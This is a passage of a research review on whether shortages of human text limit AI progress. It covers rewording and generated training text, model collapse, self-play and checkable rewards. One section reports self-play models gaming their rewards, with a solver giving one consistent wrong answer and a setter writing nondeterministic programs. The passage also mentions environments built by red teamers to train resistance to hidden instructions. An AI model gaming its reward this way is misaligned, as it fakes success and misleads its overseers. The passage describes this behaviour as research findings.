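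This reply works only for some software improvements. Suppose AI researchers find a way to make the same chips do the work of a hundred times as many, for example by running each model much faster. The best training run then needs ten times as much text, about 410 trillion tokens, so the shortage returns even with no new chips. If they instead find a way for models to learn as much from one token as current models learn from ten, the same run needs less text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, but they don't know how much of that decline comes from learning more from the same data.

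Forethought is counting on the second kind of gain, because it expects AI systems that have become superhuman at AI research to invent a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm. In principle there is plenty of room for improvement, since the usable part of the web contains around 100 trillion distinct tokens, 500,000 times the 200 million words an adult has taken in. Even a modest increase in how much a model learns from each page would help more than several years of new web text.

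Until AI systems reach parity with human researchers, companies will keep adding chips, and their demand for text will grow as they do. A shortage of text could therefore delay parity.

Better software also can't recover information missing from the available text, such as the results of failed runs behind a published training method. An AI system would have to guess those results from general principles, get the private records or run the experiments again.

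## Text written by models as training data

A developer who is short of human text can have a model generate more, as in ensemble distillation. If this worked without limit, developers could make up for any shortage of text by using more compute, and each model could generate its successor's training set.

### Rewording existing documents

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and generated text. With large training sets, a mixture of one-third reworded pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training only on reworded pages was no faster than training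 on ordinary ones, and training only on invented "textbooks" was notably worse.

Part of that speed-up probably comes from cleaning the data. Kang and colleagues started from an unfiltered web crawl and measured loss on a curated collection that included Wikipedia articles, so rewording a messy page as an encyclopedia article made the training text more like the test text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford avoided this problem in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) by measuring loss on the same kind of web text as their starting data. They took 164,000 documents, totalling 200 million tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B reword each one up to 32 times. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original and reworded documents, with repeated passes and heavy weight decay. Rewording lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, and the benefit had almost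 levelled off at 32 versions.

Joining the generated pieces into one long "megadoc" worked better. One version strings together all the rewordings of a document, with the original last. The other splits the original into sections and inserts between them generated explanations of how the next section follows from what came before. The table shows the results with 32 generated pieces per document. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the average lengths and the reported savings.

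| Method | Tokens generated | Data saving | Real text this replaces | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewordings | 3.7 billion | 1.48-fold | 96 million tokens | 5% |
| Rewordings joined together | 3.7 billion | 1.64-fold | 128 million tokens | 6% |
| Original with explanations inserted | 2.2 billion | 1.80-fold | 160 million tokens | 9% |

It took about 39 reworded tokens, or 14 tokens of explanation, to replace one fresh token. Kim and colleagues suggest that putting the original last helps because reconstructing a detailed document from a looser version is harder than the reverse and teaches the model more. Megadocs also let the model make more passes over the data before it overfits. The savings add to those from ensembles.

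A 1.8-fold saving is small compared with the gap between models and people. Some of the improvement may also come from knowledge the student got from Llama 3.1, whose training set was about 75,000 times as large as the student's real text.

The benefit may also shrink in larger models. Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to paraphrases as well as to repeated text. At 20 tokens per parameter, it implies that unlimited paraphrases are worth about 70% of the original text to a model with 600 million parameters, but only 3% to one with 7 billion. The 3% figure is a long extrapolation, and the paraphraser was weak, with only 1.7 billion parameters. But a better paraphraser might not help much, since Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text. If that holds generally, smarter AI systems won't automatically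 be better at rewording text to train their successors.

### Generating related documents without a stronger teacher

The company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from, so experiments that borrow an outside generator say little about self-improvement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, note that a teacher's text can be as much as seven times as effective as real data, but that the student's progress soon levels off near the teacher's own performance. Their method therefore uses nothing but the original collection:

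1. Train a model on the collection in the usual way.
2. Find pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.
3. Train the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from the collection, save what it writes, and train a new model from scratch on the real and generated text together.

Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, so it makes little use of connections between documents. The generated documents differ from their sources in more than wording. For example, given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans, and a piece comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

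Yang and colleagues compared this method with repeating the real text 20 times and with training on far more real text. *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang's 2026 doctoral thesis, adds a larger model. The last two columns give the improvement from generated text as a share of the improvement from extra real text.

| Model and training length | Distinct real text | Average score, repeated text | With generated text | With more real text | Share recovered, questions | Share recovered, predicting web text |
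|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 42% | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 48% | 17% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 58% | 29% |

The 58% represents a gain of only 1.3 percentage points out of a possible 2.3, and the method recovered only 29% of the improvement in predicting unseen web text. In the larger runs, the comparison model was supposed to have 20 times as much distinct text, but it had less than ten times as much because the collection held only 482 billion tokens. The comparison also matches only the tokens processed in training, which leaves out the compute for generating up to 250 billion tokens. Even so, the larger model gained more than the smaller one without a teacher, contrary to what the paraphrasing formula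 would suggest. Evidently, 20 passes over the text had not extracted everything the model could learn from it.

The generated text was less reliable than its sources. Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 15.1% of the documents generated in the smaller run and 8.7% of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Training the next generator on such text would risk passing the errors on.

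### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues warned in papers from 2023 and 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get steadily worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare subjects tend to disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and each model writes a million documents to train the next. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first million documents never mention the disease. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. By the tenth generation, the chance that the disease has disappeared is 84%. A subject that comes up once in a thousand documents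 is almost certain to survive. Real models reproduce these frequencies less accurately and often favour likely phrases, which speeds up the loss.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the effect of training on model-written text depends on whether the old data is kept. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and used the new stories to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose with every round. By the eighth round, one model wrote "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

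A simple linear model explains the difference. Suppose each batch of generated data brings in one unit of error. If each batch replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n. If the developer keeps everything, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the data and contributes 1/i² units, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the developer discards the originals but generates a larger collection each time, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. The language models behaved in the same way, so keeping the originals, and not just having more text, prevented collapse.

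Keeping the original data does not fully prevent degradation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Avoiding collapse also does not guarantee that synthetic data helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

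Later studies have therefore asked how much generated text is safe. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of reworded text settled at around 30%. They saw no sign of collapse from a single round of reworded text, but mixtures with invented textbooks did show the pattern expected from collapse. This makes sense because a reworded page is based on a human original and can keep the rare subjects it mentions, while an invented textbook contains only what the model happens to generate.

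Studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate more synthetic text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested synthetic shares from zero to 50% in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones could take about twice as much synthetic text for the same loss of performance. Yang likewise used 25% generated text for the model with 6 billion parameters and 12.5% for the one with 3 billion. Kang and colleagues found a slight tendency the other way, with larger models doing a little worse on two-thirds reworded text than on one-third. None of these results suggests that a model could train mostly on its predecessor's writing.

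Model collapse is unlikely to stop AI companies from improving their models, because they can keep their human text and check what they add to it. This remedy is less useful for a method that an AI system has just invented, because there is no human text about it to keep. Records of real experiments would have to replace that text.

### How generated text can help without new facts

A generated document depends on the prompt, some random numbers and the model's parameters, which came from the training text. Generating the document adds no new observations of the world, so it can't contain more facts about the world than the training text and prompt did. The formal version of this is the data processing inequality from information theory, by which processing data cannot add information about the data's source.

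Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out every good chess strategy from the rules, so games of chess would teach it nothing. A real learner, with limited computing power, can learn a lot from them, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. For a file of random passwords, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. For a file that repeats one line, the loss falls immediately, so the area is small. Data with a lot of learnable structure keeps the loss falling for a long time, so the area is large. Computation can create such structure from simple rules, but a high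 score doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

An experiment in Yang's thesis shows how text written by a model can help another model learn ordinary facts. One passage may connect A with B and another B with C, but a model trained on both often fails to connect A with C. Yang took a collection of articles totaling about a million tokens and had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and things in them, then write 455 million tokens about how these were related. Further training on this text raised a Llama model's score on questions about the articles from 39.5% to 56.2% when it answered without access to them. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages instead. Text from a much weaker model produced the same upward trend at a lower level, so GPT-4's own knowledge can't account for all of the gain.

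Yang also analyses a simplified model in which the sources state random links between things, and generated text can add any link that follows from a chain of stated ones. Suppose there are 10,000 things and each has two stated links on average. The sources then state 0.02% of all possible links. Generated text can raise the share that a language model knows to about 63%, but no higher, because no chain of stated links connects the remaining pairs.

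A filter or checker can exceed that limit because it adds information from outside the generator. If one in 16 generated answers is right and a checker picks it out, the choice adds four bits. If half are right, it adds one bit, and if all are right, it adds none. A program can check mathematics and code by computation alone, but checking a claim about the world requires someone to make an observation.

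Some generated text adds almost no knowledge but helps a model use what it already knows. Yang describes training a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Gemini model. Its score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 8 correct answers to 15, even though about half of the answers in the training examples were wrong. Yang concludes that the examples taught the model a way of reasoning, and that it already had the ability from pretraining. Teaching a model something absent from its pretraining would probably take much more data.

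### Training on sequences with no human source

If computation can create learnable structure, a model might learn something useful from data that has nothing to do with people. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Each sequence follows a new random rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies the same principle to randomly generated languages, and *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) also tests music and protein sequences.

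Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these grids before ordinary pretraining. The models typically ended with a loss about 0.04 to 0.06 lower, or 4–6% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and reached the usual final loss up to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the grids even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

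Most of this gain has not held up. In October 2026, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reproduced a 5.4% improvement and then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. That change improved the model trained without grids by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the models with and without grids. With equal compute, no synthetic first stage gave a lower loss than using the whole budget on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Synthetic data probably beat real text in earlier studies because those studies restarted the training schedule between stages, which harms models trained on ordinary text in both stages.

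The synthetic stage still helped in one case, when it used extra compute rather than compute taken from ordinary training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Abstract practice may therefore supply a little of what a child brings to language, but it is least useful to the companies with the most text.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, uses no natural text for training. One network writes short programs and another learns to predict their output. Both start with random parameters. The researchers reward the first network for output that pushes the second network's parameters along the direction in which they have been moving, a sign that the output builds on something learnable. Rewarding difficulty alone would fail, because the first network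 could produce random bytes, which are hard to predict.

With more compute, the second network got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music that it had never seen. Training on programs drawn at random from the same language brought much slower improvement. The first network had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while a search of 164 million random programs found none. The second network also learned to reverse strings and recall matched pairs from examples in its prompt, with almost perfect accuracy. Small BabyLM models could not reliably learn from prompts. Compute can apparently supply a basic form of this ability without human text, although reversing strings and recalling pairs are much simpler tasks than following a manual.

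To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + C/D_u^g

Here D_c is the amount of information about the particular world the text came from, such as names, dates and the meanings of words. D_u is the amount of structure common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the loss falls towards a floor that depends on the missing facts. The loss fell with compute at a similar rate to that of models trained on natural data. The paper cautiously takes this as a sign that much of the benefit of training on more text comes from the common structure. If so, compute could replace that part of the training text.

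The evidence for this is still limited. The researchers used natural text and DNA to choose their training settings, though not for training itself, and none of their models had more than 25 million parameters. Hand-designed artificial grammars worked better for text and code. The researchers warn that their method can't teach facts about the real world (Xinhua, *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data*, 2026). They suggest that it might extend what a model has already learned from human text, which would be closer to what an AI company needs, but they haven't tested this yet.

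## Self-play and tasks a computer can check

Practice that an AI system generates for itself helps most when something outside the system can check it. In board games, and to some extent in mathematics and programming, a computer can do all the checking. The system can then go well beyond the best human examples. AI research would be much easier to automate if a computer could check its results in the same way.

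### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without seeing any human games. DeepMind gave it the exact rules, so it could compute the position after any move and play whole games as fast as its chips allowed. The rules also determine who has won, so nobody had to judge the play.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned. Like EfficientZero V2, AlphaZero searches ahead before each move and trains its network to match the search results, but it searches with the real rules instead of a learned world model. It runs 800 simulations per move. The network also learns to predict the final result from any position. AlphaZero started with random parameters and played against itself, so its opponent got stronger as it improved.

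| Game | Games against itself | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28 games and drew 72.

AlphaZero was not sample-efficient. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games, and AlphaZero played about 300 times as many. It could play so many because simulating a game takes little computation, although DeepMind still used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. Its skill was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

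### One training step for a language model

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards carries part of this method over to language models. The developer needs problems and a program that can mark the answers, but no worked solutions. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The answer is 8. A simplified training step goes like this:

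1. The model writes eight attempts, each with its reasoning. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with 8. Two attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0.
3. The program subtracts the average score of 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

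After many such steps on many problems, the model finds right answers more often. But the mark applies to the whole attempt, so if a right attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces the mistake too.

If all eight attempts get the same mark, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) therefore drops problems that the model always or never solves. It takes half of its practice from problems solved only once or twice in eight attempts.

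### How much a mark can teach

Information theory limits what a model can learn from a right-or-wrong mark. If the model succeeds with probability p, the mark carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A mark that always comes out the same way carries no information. In his 2025 essay *bits per sample*, Patel compares this with pretraining, where the text supplies the right answer. Seeing an answer to which the model gave probability p provides −log₂ p bits. The table assumes an answer one token long.

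| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong mark | Bits from seeing the answer | Chance that eight attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8% |

The model therefore learns least from a mark when it is worst at the task. Patel adds that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as the next tenfold rise, so a model that started with no skill would spend most of its training learning almost nothing.

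Attempts are also long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that a model generates over 10,000 tokens to attempt a hard reasoning problem and perhaps a million for a task that takes a skilled person an hour or two. Each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information, whereas each token late in pretraining gives it about 3 bits. On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

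These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that they may matter less than they seem. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Much of the information in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, which would be close to impossible if only the number of bits mattered. It argues that this happens because every bit from a mark is about success at the task, while most bits from pretraining are about something else. It adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

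The same essay agrees with Patel that this works only on a model that is already strong. A few well-targeted bits of information can adjust a skill the model nearly has, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. This also helps explain why older game-playing programs, which had to learn everything from rewards, needed so much practice.

AlphaZero partly avoided the limit because its search gave the network a target at every move, so it learned far more than one bit from each game. Developers have found it hard to give language models similarly detailed feedback, but people get it from their surroundings. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns very little from whether her last company succeeded or failed, and a great deal from what happened while she was running it.

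### Models that set their own problems

An opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where each result gives the most information. Patel thinks this is one reason self-play has worked so well in games. A language model can get a similar benefit by setting itself problems it can solve only some of the time.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve short programming puzzles. The model must predict a program's output from its input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The system runs each proposed program twice in Python and rejects it if it fails or gives different outputs.

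The model also earns a reward for setting a good puzzle. The reward is zero if the model's attempts at the puzzle all succeed or all fail, and otherwise one minus the success rate. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. This favours harder puzzles than the 50% rule would, although marking an attempt at a one-in-eight puzzle right or wrong gives only 0.54 bits of information.

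In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead had models play noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a negotiation game against themselves. Both teams then tested their models on human-written problems. The averages below cover coding and mathematics for Absolute Zero, and mathematics and general reasoning for SPIRAL, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Starting model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
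|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3, 4 billion | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3, 8 billion | 39.5 | 49.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems from people. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver, and reported gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

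"Zero data" is a misleading description of these methods, because every starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. The results also depend heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero raised the Llama model's score by only 3.2 points, and SPIRAL raised another Llama model's by 2.0. The smallest Qwen model levelled off on the puzzles it trained on, while the two larger ones kept improving.

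SPIRAL's results suggest that self-play mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Training on the poker game alone raised the smaller Qwen model's average to 43.4, achieving most of the gain from training on all three games. A simple card game contains no algebra or geometry, so it can't have taught the model the mathematics in the tests. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values carried over from the games. This practice is useful, but it's different from learning a subject that the pretraining text doesn't cover.

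### Where self-play stalls

A model that sets its own problems can get worse with training if those problems aren't checked. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, in which the model predicts a program's output. Accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% when Python checked that each program ran and gave the same output twice, but fell below 1% without that check.

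Some versions rewarded the solver for agreeing with its other attempts rather than for answering correctly. Without the filter, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned it a perfect reward. Rewarding only correct answers did not prevent the collapse, because the problem-setter began writing programs whose output varied from run to run, which made the supposedly correct answers meaningless.

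A small leak in the filter was hard to detect. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the faulty puzzles, the gap in training between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score barely changed. When they let through 40%, the solver's accuracy on this kind of puzzle fell to 0.4%.

Even the sound runs stopped improving. The model learned quickly from new puzzles for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, and then hardly at all. By the end, fewer than 1% of the puzzles it proposed were usable. A larger model might take longer to run out of usable puzzles. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that models talking to copies of themselves similarly drift towards the same few themes, whatever the starting topic.

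Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied a longer run with 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. When they rewarded the problem-setter only for difficulty, it eventually wrote theorems with long, tangled conclusions. Over 80% of them joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. These theorems were hard enough to earn the problem-setter a reward, but practising on them did not help much with the originals.

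To fix this, they had the setter write a simpler problem related to a particular unsolved theorem, and had another copy of the model grade the problem for relevance and clarity. With both changes, the model was projected to eventually solve 67.1% of problems, compared with 65.5% without the grader. When the setter was not given unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

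Most of the benefit therefore came from having target problems, which were drawn from a collection of human-written mathematics problems. A later method, *CompassPlay* (2026), also relies on outside problems. It rewards the setter for new tasks that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. For coding, those reference problems come with known solutions.

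Needing a target is less of a handicap for AI research than it sounds, because an AI company always has real problems to solve, such as a training run that keeps failing. But someone still has to break such a problem into smaller ones that the system can sometimes solve.

### Mathematics beyond human examples

AI systems have also found mathematical results that people had missed. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch improved on the best known answer to the eight-dimensional cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose without any three lying in a line. It found a set of 512 points, while the largest set mathematicians had found had 496. In 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969, that works even for complex numbers.

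No human had produced either result for a model to copy. Both systems therefore went beyond human work in a field where checking an answer takes little compute, as AlphaZero did in chess. People still chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers.

These results are weak evidence of how efficiently the models learn. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly wrote short programs, a computer scored each one, and the best went back into the prompt as starting points for further attempts. The model's parameters never changed, so the improvement came from search rather than training.

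The experiment by Bailey and colleagues makes it easier to separate the effects of training and search. After 200 rounds of self-play, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had only four attempts at each problem, while the small one had eight in every round, or about 1,600 in total, so part of the small model's success came from having more attempts.

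Training did contribute, because the model solved more problems with it than by making repeated attempts without learning from them. It also solved nearly a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, though it made about twice as many attempts in total. Its success rate within eight fresh attempts rose steadily, which making more attempts can't explain.

Training can also be part of the search for a solution. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as Bailey and colleagues describe it, has a fixed language model write variations on a hard problem, then trains on them while trying to solve the original. This is closer to how a mathematician works up to a difficult theorem through easier cases, but it uses a lot of compute on a single problem.

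Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare spending compute on training with spending it on answering questions. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer a question improved scores about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning. If that ratio holds, a company with a fixed stock of chips will often do better to let the AIs doing its research think for longer than to train them more. However, thinking for longer uses extra compute every time, while a trained skill is available to every copy of the model.

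### Data better than the best human work

In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson asks what happens when AI systems need better training data than people can supply. He calls the best data that developers can easily get from human experts, or from things experts have built, the "human-quality ceiling". Examples of such data include a recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment and a task in which the model must rebuild a complex human-written program.

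Until AI reaches the ceiling, a developer can improve its training data by discarding poor examples or paying better experts. After that, there are no better examples to copy, so an AI system has to make them itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. That takes compute, which is scarce in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson therefore expects progress to slow once AI passes the ceiling.

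He doesn't expect it to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are usually easier than solving it. People already build tasks on which models learn to outperform them. Ord's account of reinforcement learning supports this for narrow skills. Programs trained to play Go or Atari games passed human level with no visible slowdown. Progress should be harder near the top of the human range for a model that mainly imitates people.

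The part of Davidson's reply about checking answers is well supported wherever a reliable checker exists, such as Lean for the proofs in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues. The part about setting problems is weaker, because a problem can be easy to set and check but useless for training. For example, it is easy to multiply two enormous prime numbers, ask for the factors and check the answer, but a model that never finds the factors learns nothing. The setter has to produce problems that the solver can sometimes solve and that lead towards something worth knowing, and the setters studied by Pu and Bailey eventually failed to meet one of these requirements.

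Davidson also notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect is probably small. This comparison is reassuring mainly for work a computer can check, because companies have directed so much of their reinforcement learning at mathematics and code. *J-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to work that no program can check by training a third model as a judge, but researchers have explored this approach much less.

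### The experts behind the tasks

For now, AI companies depend on people to create much of this practice material. Forethought says data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from using crowds of ordinary workers to using specialists with formal qualifications. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into training environments.

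The available spending figures are rough. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. It also cites guesses that companies use about 20% of their compute to generate data, which would cost each of them billions more. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry supplying expert data and training environments earns billions a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

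Money can't always buy the expertise quickly. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist instructions hidden in the material they read, and designing those tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and warned that working too fast would produce "slop".

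The experts contribute in two ways, which the table of success rates helps to separate. Their worked examples take a model from almost never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, at which point its scores start to provide useful information. Their tasks and scoring rules then let the model improve by practice. A stronger general model may need fewer examples because it starts with a higher success rate, but it still needs tasks to practise on.

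Models could also take over the second job, and in Absolute Zero they already do for small programming puzzles. Formal mathematics is almost as convenient, as Bailey and colleagues acknowledge, because the setter only has to write down a theorem and Lean checks the proof. In other fields, the setter would have to build the whole environment and a way to score the results. For a task in AI research, that could mean preparing a codebase, choosing an experiment small enough to repeat many times, and designing a score that a model can't raise by cheating.

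## AI systems doing AI research beyond their training data

A more sample-efficient learning method would be among the most valuable discoveries an automated researcher could make, because later models would need less data to learn everything else. But the systems searching for it would still be inefficient learners. Their inefficiency may only start to matter much when they move from methods that people have documented thoroughly to ones they invent themselves.

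### Human–AI parity and the paradigm tax

At human–AI parity, a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would using no AI developed after 2020. In his Forethought essay, Davidson expects AI systems at that point to be faster, far more numerous and better read than people, but to need more data to learn a new skill and to be worse at transferring it to new situations. Since people and AI systems would be good at different things, he guesses that together they might contribute ten times as much as the people alone.

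He argues that this uneven mix of abilities leads to a "paradigm tax":

1. AI systems reach parity with the help of a huge amount of human material about current methods, including millions of posts and tutorials, billions of lines of code and a large stock of training environments.
2. They then invent new methods, some perhaps as important as the transformer, along with new programming languages and new ways to organise research.
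3. People have written almost nothing about these inventions, so the next model has little to learn from.
4. Because models need a lot of data to master anything, the next model understands the new methods less deeply than the old ones. Its research may fall below human level wherever it depends on them.
5. The company has to spend time and compute on closing the gap, or avoid the new methods and lose their benefits.

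Davidson argues that AI systems could be bad at using their own inventions because discovering an idea takes less understanding than mastering it. He notes that physicists today understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

Davidson argues that an AI system would have to write a collection of texts as broad and varied as the human literature on the transformer to teach the next model a new method through its training text. He thinks a handful of AI-written papers would help less than one might expect. He doesn't expect training to become sample-efficient enough for a single write-up to be enough until late in the intelligence explosion.

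Companies could deal with AI's lower sample efficiency by improving the learning algorithm, finding better ways to generate training text, or making models better at learning from long prompts. AI research also happens in their own offices, unlike work in most other fields, so they can see where their systems fail and build practice tasks to match. Human experts could help in the early stages.

Generating the text should take little compute. The 455 million tokens that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Yang's experiment gave a Llama model about four-fifths of the benefit of looking things up in the source articles, yet they would make up only 0.003% of a 15-trillion-token training set. A company could do the same for hundreds of new methods. But Yang's articles already contained the facts. With a new training method, somebody first has to spend compute running it at different sizes and settings to find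 out where it fails.

### Inventing a learning method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a learning method they have never read about. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about four chips running for a month, and no internet access. Each had to devise a new way of training a language model after pretraining, run the experiments and write up the results. Epoch AI compared the improvements from their methods with those from SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

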